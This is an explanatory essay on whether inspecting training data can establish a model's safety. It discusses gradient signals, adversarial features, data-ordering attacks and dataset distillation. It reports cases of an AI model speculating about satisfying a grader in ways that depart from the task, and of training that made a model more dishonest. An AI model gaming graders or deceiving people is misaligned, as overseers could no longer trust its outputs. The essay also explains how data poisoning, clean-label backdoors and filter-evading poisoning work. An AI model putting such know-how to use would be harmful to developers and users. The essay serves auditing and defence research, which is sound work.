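# Human inspection of training data as a safety audit

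## What an inspection of training data is meant to show

Data inspection means having a person or a language model judge the examples in a training set by reading or looking at them. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems inspect data to remove material they do not want a model to learn from. Outside auditors and regulators are also interested in data inspection, because a person can read the contents of a dataset but not those of a trained model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how one developer built a language model, divides the developer's safety work into filtering harmful content out of the training data and further training aimed at safe behaviour.

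Inspecting training data for safety relies on the inference that a model should behave harmlessly if its training data looks harmless. A growing number of experiments cast doubt on this inference. Training adjusts a model's numbers in response to statistical patterns in the examples, and those patterns need not match what the examples mean to a person.

### Training, step by step

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. Before training, the weights are close to random and the output is noise.

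Training sets a model's weights by repeating one procedure over many examples. The developer feeds in an example, such as the opening words of a sentence, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next word. A loss function then compares those probabilities with the actual next word and gives a single number, which is high if the model gave that word a low probability. For each weight, the training program works out whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent, and the change that an example makes to the weights is that example's gradient signal. Manning's *How does GPT Learn?*, a textbook chapter, warns that "learning" is a misleading word for this process because it is mechanical optimisation and involves no understanding.

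Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining gives the model its general command of language, using hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) or more, according to Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller dataset, to fit it for a task or shape how it responds. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) changed the behaviour of small models with fine-tuning sets of about 150 prompts and responses, which a person could read in an afternoon. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small added set. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are in that set.

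Much of the text in these datasets no longer comes from people. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Ordinary training data also contains model-written text. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) lists synthetic data from other models among the sources. An inspector is therefore often reading machine-written text, which lacks the usual clues to an author's intention.

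An adversary can attack a model by inserting or modifying some of its training samples, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls data poisoning. One common aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker adds the trigger, perhaps a small pattern in the corner of a photograph, to some training examples and later to the input they want the finished model to get wrong. In clean-label poisoning the attacker does not control the labels, so a poisoned picture of a dog is still labelled "dog", and an inspector who checks labels against pictures will find no mismatch.

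### How people inspect training data

The oldest method is to have people annotate a random sample. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes doing this for a large collection of web text in 22 languages. For each language, annotators checked 50 random documents from each of four groups of web crawls and flagged any that looked pornographic, looked unnatural or were in the wrong language. For most languages, pornography and wrong-language text each made up between 0 and 3% of the sample. Unnatural text averaged around 10%, and 31% of the Asturian documents were in another language.

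Nobody can annotate a whole pretraining corpus by hand, so developers write rules to screen it instead. The simplest rule is a list of forbidden words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of commonly used filters, covers word lists for sexual vocabulary and hate speech, as well as classifiers, which are small models trained on labelled examples to recognise toxic text. Developers often use a word list first and then a classifier. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an attempt to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of a model, a classifier judged the content of any document containing two or more blocked terms. Someone also has to check the list itself. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects the models trained on it, researchers labelled 529 documents by hand, 230 of which depicted AI or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict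 with people. They aimed for a blocklist that would catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data.

More recently, developers have used LLM judges, which are large language models that rate or flag text on request, to read training data. A judge can follow a written rubric and does not tire, but reading still costs money. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes a setup for auditing Slovak web text that makes this cost explicit. A language model acting as auditor has eleven tools and a fixed inspection budget. It can count and group documents without using the budget, but each document it opens uses one unit.

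When Anthropic reviewed the training of Claude Opus 4.8, it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs. An earlier model summarised each transcript and rated the summary for surprising or concerning conduct, and several researchers read the summaries and some of the transcripts. They found, among other things, that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the point of the task. This review differs somewhat from reading a dataset before training, because the transcripts record what the model was already doing.

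All these methods can fail because they don't cover the right part of the data. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, estimates that an attacker would need to plant 287 million tokens to succeed against a training run of 100 trillion tokens with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. That is 0.00029% of the corpus. If the poisoned documents were of average length, a person who read a thousand documents at random would have about a 0.3% chance of coming across any of them. Reading more would in principle fix this, but the more fundamental objection to inspection would apply even if someone read every line.

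### Three questions that an audit may have to answer

People who commission an audit of training data may want to answer any of three questions, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

The contents question is what is in the dataset. Reading the data is the natural way to find out, and it often works well. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) manually audited 205 language-specific web corpora and found at least 15 with no usable text, a fault that anyone who knew the language could see. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a collection of scanned documents that lawyers had assembled for litigation. It found wrong labels, identification codes stamped on the pages, and pages that appeared in both the training and test sets. It advises auditors to find out how a corpus was put together, because each kind of source has its own typical defects.

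The learning question is what a given model will learn from the data, which depends on the model and the training recipe as well as the text. Ye and colleagues found several thousand ordinary-looking datasets that gave one small model some unwanted behaviour, then fine-tuned five other models on each of them. The behaviour appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets. Some datasets failed to reproduce their effect when the researchers trained the original model on them a second time. The data therefore plays a large part in the outcome but does not fully determine it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by defining the problem as estimating the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will produce a particular failure, such as flattery or deception. Chen, Lee and colleagues write that reading the data at face value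 is often not enough to settle the matter.

Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonest behaviour, and it removed that training for the next model. Anthropic does not say that anyone had read the material beforehand to look for such an effect, so the case shows that the effect surprised the developer, but not that an inspection failed.

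The third question, the safety question, is whether the resulting model is safe. The answer depends on much that no dataset contains: later training, the safeguards around the model, who uses it and what they use it for. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, filtering unsafe pictures out of the pretraining data reduced unsafe output, but some remained even when the filter had removed every picture it judged unsafe. Fine-tuning on only safe pictures then raised the rate again for every model in the experiment. An auditor could have correctly certified each of those datasets as clean even though the models trained on them still produced unsafe output.

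### The argument and its two readings

The case against relying on inspection is a short argument:

1. Inspection judges semantic content, that is, what an example means to a competent reader.
2. Training responds to the gradient signal, the change that the example makes to the model's parameters.
3. Semantic content and gradient signal can come apart without any visible sign.
4. Therefore a clean inspection does not establish what a model will learn from the data.

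Premise 2 roughly describes how the software works. Premise 1 is true almost by definition, but it is easy to overstate, because a reader who judges meaning can still reason from meaning to effect. Someone who knows that models fine-tuned on insecure code have become hostile in unrelated conversations will consider that risk when reading the next batch of insecure code. Chen and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure. A language model reads a sample of the data and rates how strongly and how broadly the sample favours misbehaviour. A statistical formula then combines the rating with facts about the model and the type of failure to produce forecasts that are clearly better than chance. Premise 1 therefore rules out only knowledge of effects that have no trace in the data's meaning.

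The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which is an empirical claim. Its best-known support is *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), in which a teacher model that preferred owls wrote out sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Suppose an inspector has two such files, one from the owl-loving teacher and one from an ordinary teacher, and cannot tell them apart. Any verdict based on reading must be the same for both files, but training on them has different effects, so the verdict is wrong about one of them however careful the inspector was. One such pair is enough for the conclusion to follow, though it doesn't show that such pairs are common. Researchers also disagree about the conditions that produce them, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the phenomenon to LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning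 method, rather than to training in general. Whether two files can be told apart also depends on the inspector, since a statistical test or a better judge might separate files that look identical to a person.

People draw two different conclusions from the argument. The stronger is that inspection is worthless, because a clean result gives an auditor no evidence about what the model will learn. The weaker is that inspection is not sufficient, so an auditor also needs other evidence. The four steps support only the weaker conclusion, because a clean result can make a claim about the model more likely without establishing it.

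As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that one dataset in ten would have a harmful effect, and that an inspector passes 90% of the harmless datasets and 40% of the harmful ones. Out of 100 datasets, the inspector passes 81 harmless and 4 harmful, so a clean result lowers the chance of harm from 10% to about 4.7%. This reduction is useful but falls far short of assurance that a dataset is harmless. The strong reading would be true only if the inspector passed harmful datasets as often as harmless ones. If the inspector passed 90% of both, the chance of harm after a clean result would still be 10%.

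The weaker reading therefore requires only a reliable demonstration that data can pass a competent inspection and still make a model worse than a control model trained on comparable data. A critic would have to show that the known cases all contained some sign a reasonable inspector should have caught, or that the effect disappears under the conditions in which developers actually train. The strong reading requires much more evidence, namely experiments in which readers did no better than guessing on the kind of data developers ordinarily use, and any finding that inspection improves the resulting model counts against it. For example, *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering out documents about biological threats kept the model from acquiring the knowledge in them. Such results are unsurprising when the danger consists of facts, because a model can hardly learn a laboratory method from text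 that never describes or implies it. They are weaker evidence about dispositions such as dishonesty, which a dataset may instil without describing.

How the data was chosen also matters. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that looked natural but whose effects language models failed to predict, and the machine-learning researchers who then read a selection of them did only a little better than chance. This is strong evidence about what an adversary with a search program could get past a reader, but much weaker evidence about datasets that nobody designed to deceive, on which the same readers might do considerably better.

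## What a reader sees in an example and what training takes from it

The case against relying on inspection contrasts a training example's semantic content with its gradient signal. Both terms need more exact definitions before it is clear how the two can differ.

The semantic content of an example is what a competent reader would report about it, including its subject, whether its label fits and whether it is harmful. Two examples have the same semantic content for a reader who would report the same things about both. Semantic content depends on the reader, since a radiologist can find a fracture in an X-ray that looks normal to a layperson.

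A formula makes the gradient signal exact. Write w for the full list of weights, z for the example and L(w, z) for the loss on it. The gradient ∇L(w, z) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. One step of gradient descent is then:

w_new = w − η ∇L(w, z)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. The gradient signal, the change in the weights, is therefore −η ∇L(w, z). It depends on the example, the loss function, the learning rate and the model's current weights, but not on any reader.

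### The effect of one training step

Auditors usually want to know about a model's behaviour rather than its weights. Let B(w) be any measurement of behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the probability that the model gives a false answer to some fixed question. For a small step, the change in B is roughly the change in each weight times the rate at which B responds to that weight, added up over all the weights. This multiply-and-add operation is called a dot product:

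B(w_new) − B(w) ≈ ∇B(w) · (w_new − w)

Substituting the gradient signal for the change in weights gives the effect of training on z:

ΔB ≈ −η ∇B(w) · ∇L(w, z)

Training on z raises B if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, lowers B if they point in similar directions, and leaves B almost unchanged if they are perpendicular. The example's meaning to a person affects this result only through ∇L(w, z).

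Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived this formula in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* for the case where B is the loss on a test example. A positive dot product then means that the training step improves the model's performance on that example, as explained in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models. To check the approximation, Garima and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images, and found a correlation of 0.978.

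The formula covers only one training step and assumes that the step is small and uses plain gradient descent. Other training algorithms, such as the popular Adam, need a modified version. An example's effect over a whole training run is the sum of its effects at every step that used it, each calculated with the weights the model had at the time. Influence functions and related methods are meant to estimate that total.

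The perpendicular case occurs in practice. Some people alter their photographs before publishing them so that nobody can usefully train a model on them. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) presents one way to do this and finds that the altered photographs have gradients nearly perpendicular to those of clean ones. The test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A model trained on only the clean 40% classified 88.56% of test photographs correctly, and adding the other 60%, in altered form, brought almost no benefit.

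### A worked example

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect of a detail that the reader cannot see. The model is f(x) = w·x, where x has two coordinates, and the loss is ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the target. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (f(x) − y)x. The learning rate is 0.1, and the behaviour of interest is the model's output on a probe input p = (0, 10).

Suppose a reader can see only the first coordinate of each input. The examples (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), both with target 1, then look identical. The table shows the result of one training step on each example from two starting points. The output on the probe is 0 before every step.

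| Starting weights | Training input | Prediction before the step | Weights after the step | Change in f(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 0 | (0.1, 0.01) | +0.1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, −0.1) | 0 | (0.1, −0.01) | −0.1 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 2 | (1.9, −0.01) | −0.1 |
| (2, 0) | (1, −0.1) | 2 | (1.9, 0.01) | +0.1 |

When the weights start at (0, 0), the two examples move the probe output by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the reader cannot tell which example raises it and which lowers it. Both directions reverse when the weights start at (2, 0), because the model's prediction of 2 is above the target instead of below it, so the step moves the weights the other way. Even someone who could see both coordinates would need to know the current weights to predict the direction of the change.

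If the probe p were (10, 0), training on either example from weights of (0, 0) would raise the output on p by 1, and the reader would be right to treat the examples as interchangeable. Inspection fails in this example only for behaviour that depends on the hidden coordinate.

A hidden detail also needs to follow a pattern to have a lasting effect. In a large dataset where 0.1 and −0.1 were equally common and unrelated to the target, their effects would roughly cancel out. The detail would matter if it varied with the label, as hidden details do in some image datasets that researchers have built.

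### Images that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used such alterations to build training sets in which the visible content of each picture did not match its label:

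1. They trained an ordinary image classifier.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, then computed a small change to the pixels that made the classifier output that class.
3. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label. To a person, the result might be a normal photograph of a dog labelled "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

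In one version they picked the target class at random. In the other they derived it from the true class by a fixed rule, so every dog, for instance, got the same wrong label. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced form of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
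| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more striking result, because a classifier that had learned from what people see in those pictures would have labeled dogs as cats and scored close to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues explain the result with a theory of features, in which a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. The shape of a dog's ears is probably robust. A faint texture across the pixels may be useful but non-robust, because a tiny change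 can reverse it. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, because either lowers the loss.

An inspector would have rejected these datasets as badly labelled, although they train a fairly good classifier. The error that matters most for safety is the opposite one, passing a harmful dataset. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that the same result implies this error is also possible. Swapping the class names turns one of these datasets into a set of imperceptibly altered photographs with correct labels, and a classifier trained on it would give a particular wrong answer for 43.7% of test images. Nakkiran deduced this from the published numbers and did not test it in a separate experiment.

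Two groups have recently repeated the original experiment. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, applied the random version to five medical tasks and argue that, to a radiologist, the altered scans would look unchanged but mislabelled. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.24% on one set of tissue images (guessing would give 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (guessing would give 50%). However, the images were only 32 pixels square, and all the networks were of one type.

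Mouton and colleagues also trained networks by a method that discourages the use of non-robust features. Accuracy on the tissue images fell from 88.55% to 76.08%, so a network could reach most of the ordinary network's accuracy without these fragile patterns. This helps to explain why looking at images is often a reasonable guide to what a network will learn from them.

### What the later experiments changed

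Several researchers asked whether the new classifiers had learned from patterns that people cannot see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations had also added faint traces of the target class that were robust in the technical sense, such as a slight shift in colour. A very simple model restricted to robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly labelled set, so some of the classifiers' accuracy in that version probably came from such traces. The same model scored 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-rule set, so the classifiers' results on that set are better evidence that they learned from patterns people cannot see.

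*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a classifier can learn from mislabelled images even when their pixels are unaltered. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, ran it on the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new classifier trained only on these images and labels scored 49.7% on the normal test. In another experiment, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained on these labelled pictures then recognised real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

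Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the model that produced them, and that the original experiment was an indirect form of knowledge distillation. In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, largely accepted this but argued that the labels transfer useful features between the networks. A mediocre classifier may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new classifier trained on many such errors will learn the same association, which often gives the right answer. An inspector who checked these labels one at a time would find only mistakes, because the useful information is in the pattern of mistakes across the dataset.

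Nakkiran's experiment did the most to qualify the original finding. He built alterations that fooled one particular network but, by design, did not fool ten others trained for the same task. He then followed the fixed-rule procedure with both standard alterations and his own. With the standard alterations, the new classifier gave the true class for 23.7% of test images and the wrong class dictated by the rule for 40.4%. With his, the figures were 2.5% and 75.9%. Both datasets would look to a person like photographs with systematically wrong labels, and a person would expect the classifier to learn those labels. That is almost exactly what happened with Nakkiran's alterations, but the forecast would be much less accurate for the standard ones.

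How useful the hidden patterns are also depends on how the developer trains the model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that contained mainly non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that use no labels. They scored each result as a fraction of what the same method achieved on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the worst score across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. They conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

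*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rival explanation that does not rely on features. It proposes that a trained network's boundary between two classes runs very close to the images, dipping just below one class and rising just above the other. Altering an image pushes it a short way across the boundary. A second network trained on the altered images, with their swapped labels, then draws a boundary that happens to leave the original images on the correct side. The choice between these theories matters little for inspection, since in both the second network learns from changes that people do not notice.

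All of these experiments used images, in which a pixel can change by an amount too small to see. Words can't change this way, so a hidden signal in text would have to take another form, such as how often a writer chooses one of several equally acceptable words. The image results therefore show that training can take something from an example that a reader doesn't see, but not how large this gap is for language models.

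### The order of the examples

The order of training examples can also affect what a model learns. If the two-weight model starts from (0, 0) and is trained on (1, 0.1) and then on (1, −0.1), its output on the probe ends at about +0.0099. Reversing the order gives about −0.0099. The first step changes the weights, which slightly changes the gradient for the second example.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general form. After a series of steps on batches of examples, the weights are approximately

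w − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

where g_j is the gradient of batch j and H_j is its matrix of second derivatives, both calculated at the starting weights. The first sum is the same in any order. The second is not, because it pairs each batch with those that came before it. Since η is small, η² is smaller still, and the influence of order is normally slight. An adversary can try to make it large.

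Shumailov and colleagues did this without altering, adding or removing any examples. Rearranging the batches reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. On a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%. On a set of news articles, the same rearrangement changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers also planted backdoors using only genuine, correctly labelled images, which they selected so that the combined gradient resembled that of poisoned images. The gradients were nearly the same even though the pictures were quite different, the reverse of the worked example, in which two inputs that looked the same had different gradients.

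This attack requires access to the systems that store the data or feed it to the model, which someone who only publishes a dataset does not have. An auditor who trusts the developer to shuffle the examples at random can probably set the risk aside. Otherwise, reading the examples will not help, because nothing is wrong with any of them.

### Could a better reader find the signal?

A defender of inspection can reply that the altered photographs did contain the information, since the second classifier learned from it. If the only problem is that people can't see it, a more capable reader would solve the problem. How far this reply is right depends on whether the information is illegible to people, exists only relative to a particular model, or is absent from the dataset.

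Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to make these distinctions. Classical information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues instead fix a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. The usable information that X carries about Y is

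I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the uncertainty about Y that remains after the best prediction in V made without X, and the second is what remains when the prediction can use X. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the standard example of encryption. An encrypted letter still contains its message but offers almost no usable information to someone without the key. Decrypting it makes a great deal of information usable. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never add information in the classical sense.

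The patterns in the altered photographs of Ilyas and colleagues are mostly illegible in this sense, because many networks can use them but people hardly can. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. People picked the version a network would have chosen roughly three to seven percentage points more often than chance. Earlier studies of more obvious alterations disagreed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can reliably anticipate how a machine will label such images, while *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and the answers on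 offer. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found recognisable features in the alterations themselves. The small bias that Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues measured would be of little use to someone checking a dataset, who would not know which two classes to compare.

The defender is right that a better reader would help with illegible information, though that reader may have to be a model. For example, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a model-based search that recovers traits such as sycophancy from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Such methods extend inspection, but they compute how a model responds to the data, which is different from judging what the data means.

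Nakkiran's alterations are different because their effect depends on the weights of one particular network. They made that network give the chosen wrong answer 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network of the same design did so only 0.8% of the time. Someone can discover the effect by running the targeted network on the images, but would struggle to say what the alterations do from the images alone, however closely they looked. The signs in the worked example flipped because of the same dependence on weights.

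Crawford and colleagues describe such alterations as blind spots specific to one set of weights. New networks trained on them reached 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on standard alterations. The researchers also suggest that the two types lie on a spectrum, and that the size of the permitted change affects which type an attack produces. About 40% of successful alterations had little effect on other networks when each pixel could move by up to 3 of its 255 brightness levels, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8 levels. An auditor cannot assume that a hidden pattern belongs to one type or the other, and testing the data on a substitute model could miss an effect specific to the developer's own.

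Some information about training is not in the dataset. A folder of photographs does not show the order in which a training program will draw them, the learning rate, or what further training the developer has planned. No amount of computing power would let a reader recover these from the examples. An auditor has to get them from the developer's records or control the training run directly.

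## Synthetic training sets that look like noise

The altered photographs in those experiments still showed dogs and frogs. Researchers can also make training images from scratch by adjusting the pixels until the images produce the gradient signal they want. Some of these images show nothing that a person would recognise. Researchers usually use this technique, called dataset distillation, for the harmless purpose of compressing a large dataset into a few synthetic examples that train a model to similar accuracy.

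### How dataset distillation works

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, adjusted the data instead:

1. Start with a few images made of random pixels, and give each a class label that will not change.
2. Train a network on these images for one step.
3. Measure the updated network's loss on a batch of real images.
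4. Work out how a small change to each synthetic pixel would have altered that loss, and move every pixel in the direction that lowers it.
5. Put the network back to its starting weights and repeat from step 2.

The objective therefore has two levels. Write S for the synthetic set, D for the real data, w₀ for the starting weights and L(w, S) for the average loss on a set. The inner level is a training step on the synthetic images:

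w₁ = w₀ − η ∇L(w₀, S)

The outer level chooses the images, and the learning rate η, to make the trained network do well on real data:

minimise over S and η: L(w₁, D)

Nothing in this objective rewards images for looking like anything.

In the two-weight model from the earlier worked example, suppose that the best weights for the real data are (3, 4), the starting weights are (0, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1. One training step on the input (3, 4) with target 10 moves the weights exactly to (3, 4). The correct answer for that input is 25, so a reader who checked the example would mark it as an error, even though training on it produces the best weights. From starting weights of (1, 0), the same example leads to (3.1, 2.8) instead. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a linear model of this kind, a synthetic set needs at least as many examples as there are weights to reach the best weights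 in one step from every starting point.

When Wang and colleagues knew a network's starting weights, they could make ten synthetic images, one per digit, that raised its accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, from 12.90% to 93.76%. Training on all 60,000 real images gives about 99%. On CIFAR-10, 100 synthetic images reached 54.03%, compared with about 80% for the full dataset. The synthetic images often look like random noise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the images encoding the particular starting weights as well as the dataset.

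They then optimised the images to work on average over many random sets of starting weights. Accuracy fell to 79.5% on MNIST and 36.8% on CIFAR-10, this time with 100 images for each. The images also became easier to recognise, and one showed a ship. The images looked most like noise when the designer knew the starting weights of the network that would train on them. That situation can arise in practice, because fine-tuning often begins from a published model whose weights anyone can download. Training one such network on a single synthetic image per class gave 70.75% accuracy on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, compared with 75.57% for the full collection and 19.41% for one real photograph per class.

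### Matching a whole stretch of training

Networks normally train for thousands of steps, and optimising images through all of them takes a lot of memory and tends to be unstable. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by recording how a network's weights change during training on real data, then optimising synthetic images to produce the same changes in fewer steps.

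They first trained many networks on the real data and saved the weights after every pass through it. They call each saved sequence an expert trajectory. To improve the synthetic images, they took the weights w_t from a random point on a trajectory and trained a copy of that network for N steps on the synthetic set, which gave weights ŵ. They then compared ŵ with the weights that the expert had reached after M steps on real data, where M is much larger than N:

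loss = ‖ŵ − w_{t+M}‖² / ‖w_t − w_{t+M}‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of weights. A loss of 0 means training on the synthetic images gave the network exactly the same weights as training on the real data, and a loss of 1 means it brought the network no closer to those weights than it was at the start. The program adjusts the pixels to lower the loss.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained from random starting weights on the method's synthetic images reached 46.3% accuracy with one image per class, 65.3% with ten and 71.6% with fifty. Training on the full dataset gave 84.8%. The images in the one-per-class set are abstract but recognisable, and the ten-per-class set includes horses in different poses.

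### Where the field stands

Recent work mostly uses ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) reports 50% accuracy with ten images per class and 58.9% with fifty. *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports 60.1% with fifty, about the same as the best earlier method.

The images now seem to contribute less to figures like these than people first thought. Many methods train with soft labels. An ordinary label names one class, while a soft label gives a probability for every class. A teacher model trained on the full dataset produces these probabilities. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024) found that randomly chosen real images with soft labels did about as well as distilled ones. *DD-Ranking* (2025), a proposal for fairer comparisons, found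 that even random noise with soft labels trained networks to well above chance accuracy. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that randomly chosen real images beat every existing method in one popular family on ImageNet-1K when both had soft labels.

Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, tested seven current methods, six of which rely on image generators, against sets of real photographs. These are their ImageNet-1K results for one common network with fifty images per class:

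| Training images | Ordinary labels | Soft labels from one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Best synthetic set | 39.3% | 60.4% |
| Random real photographs | 39.2% | 60.6% |
| Best selection of real photographs | 43.5% | 61.0% |

At this scale, synthetic images have no advantage over photographs, though they do for small pictures. With fifty images per class on CIFAR-10 and ordinary labels, *DD-Ranking* reports that trajectory matching scores 20.5 percentage points above random real images and 16.5 points below the full dataset. The older finding therefore still holds, although the technique is less impressive as compression than it looked in 2018.

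Soft labels also make these training sets harder to audit. In many of these methods, the teacher produces the labels while the student trains, so a folder of images may leave out much of what the student learns from. Even if the folder included the labels, the auditor would have to read a thousand probabilities per image, and nobody can judge those by reading.

### What the images reveal, and what happens on another network

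An inspector can sometimes learn a lot from distilled images. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues distilled photographs of bananas twice, once alongside other fruit and once alongside other yellow things. The banana in the yellow set came out much greener, presumably because yellow no longer helped tell the classes apart.

*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) describes distilled images that gave a more useful clue to a model's weakness. The original dataset pairs each of four dog breeds with one kind of background in training, then changes the pairings in the test. A simple classifier built on the image model DINO-v2 scored 78% on that test, while one built on MoCo-v3 scored 36%. The images distilled with DINO-v2 showed dogs, but those distilled with MoCo-v3 showed almost nothing except backgrounds, so someone looking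 at them could have guessed that the second classifier was relying on the background instead of the dog.

Looking at distilled images is a poor way to tell whether they protect privacy, because a strange, compressed picture can still expose the photographs behind it. *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested models trained with distilled images, using attacks designed to determine whether a particular photograph was in the original dataset. The attacks still succeeded, to a degree that depended partly on how far the method had compressed the data.

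An auditor also can't tell from the images' appearance how well they will work on a different network. Trajectory matching used a simple network to make ten synthetic images per class for CIFAR-10. A new copy of that network trained on these images reached 64.3% accuracy, while three other designs reached 50.3%, 46.4% and 34.2%. *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* also found that accuracy fell on other networks and that the ranking of the synthetic datasets could change. An auditor who tested several datasets on a convenient substitute might therefore rank them wrongly for the developer's model.

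The 2025 study by Cazenavette and colleagues connects this problem with how the images look. They distilled a 100-class version of ImageNet into one image per class, for training a simple classifier on top of an existing image model. The full method stores each image as a stack of layers from coarse to fine, and applies random crops, flips and noise while optimising it. The researchers then removed these two parts separately. The table gives average accuracy on the model used to make the images and on three others:

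| Version | Appearance | Same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Fairly realistic | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| Without layers | Incoherent fine patterns | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| Without random changes | Blobs of colour | 68.6% | 33.3% |

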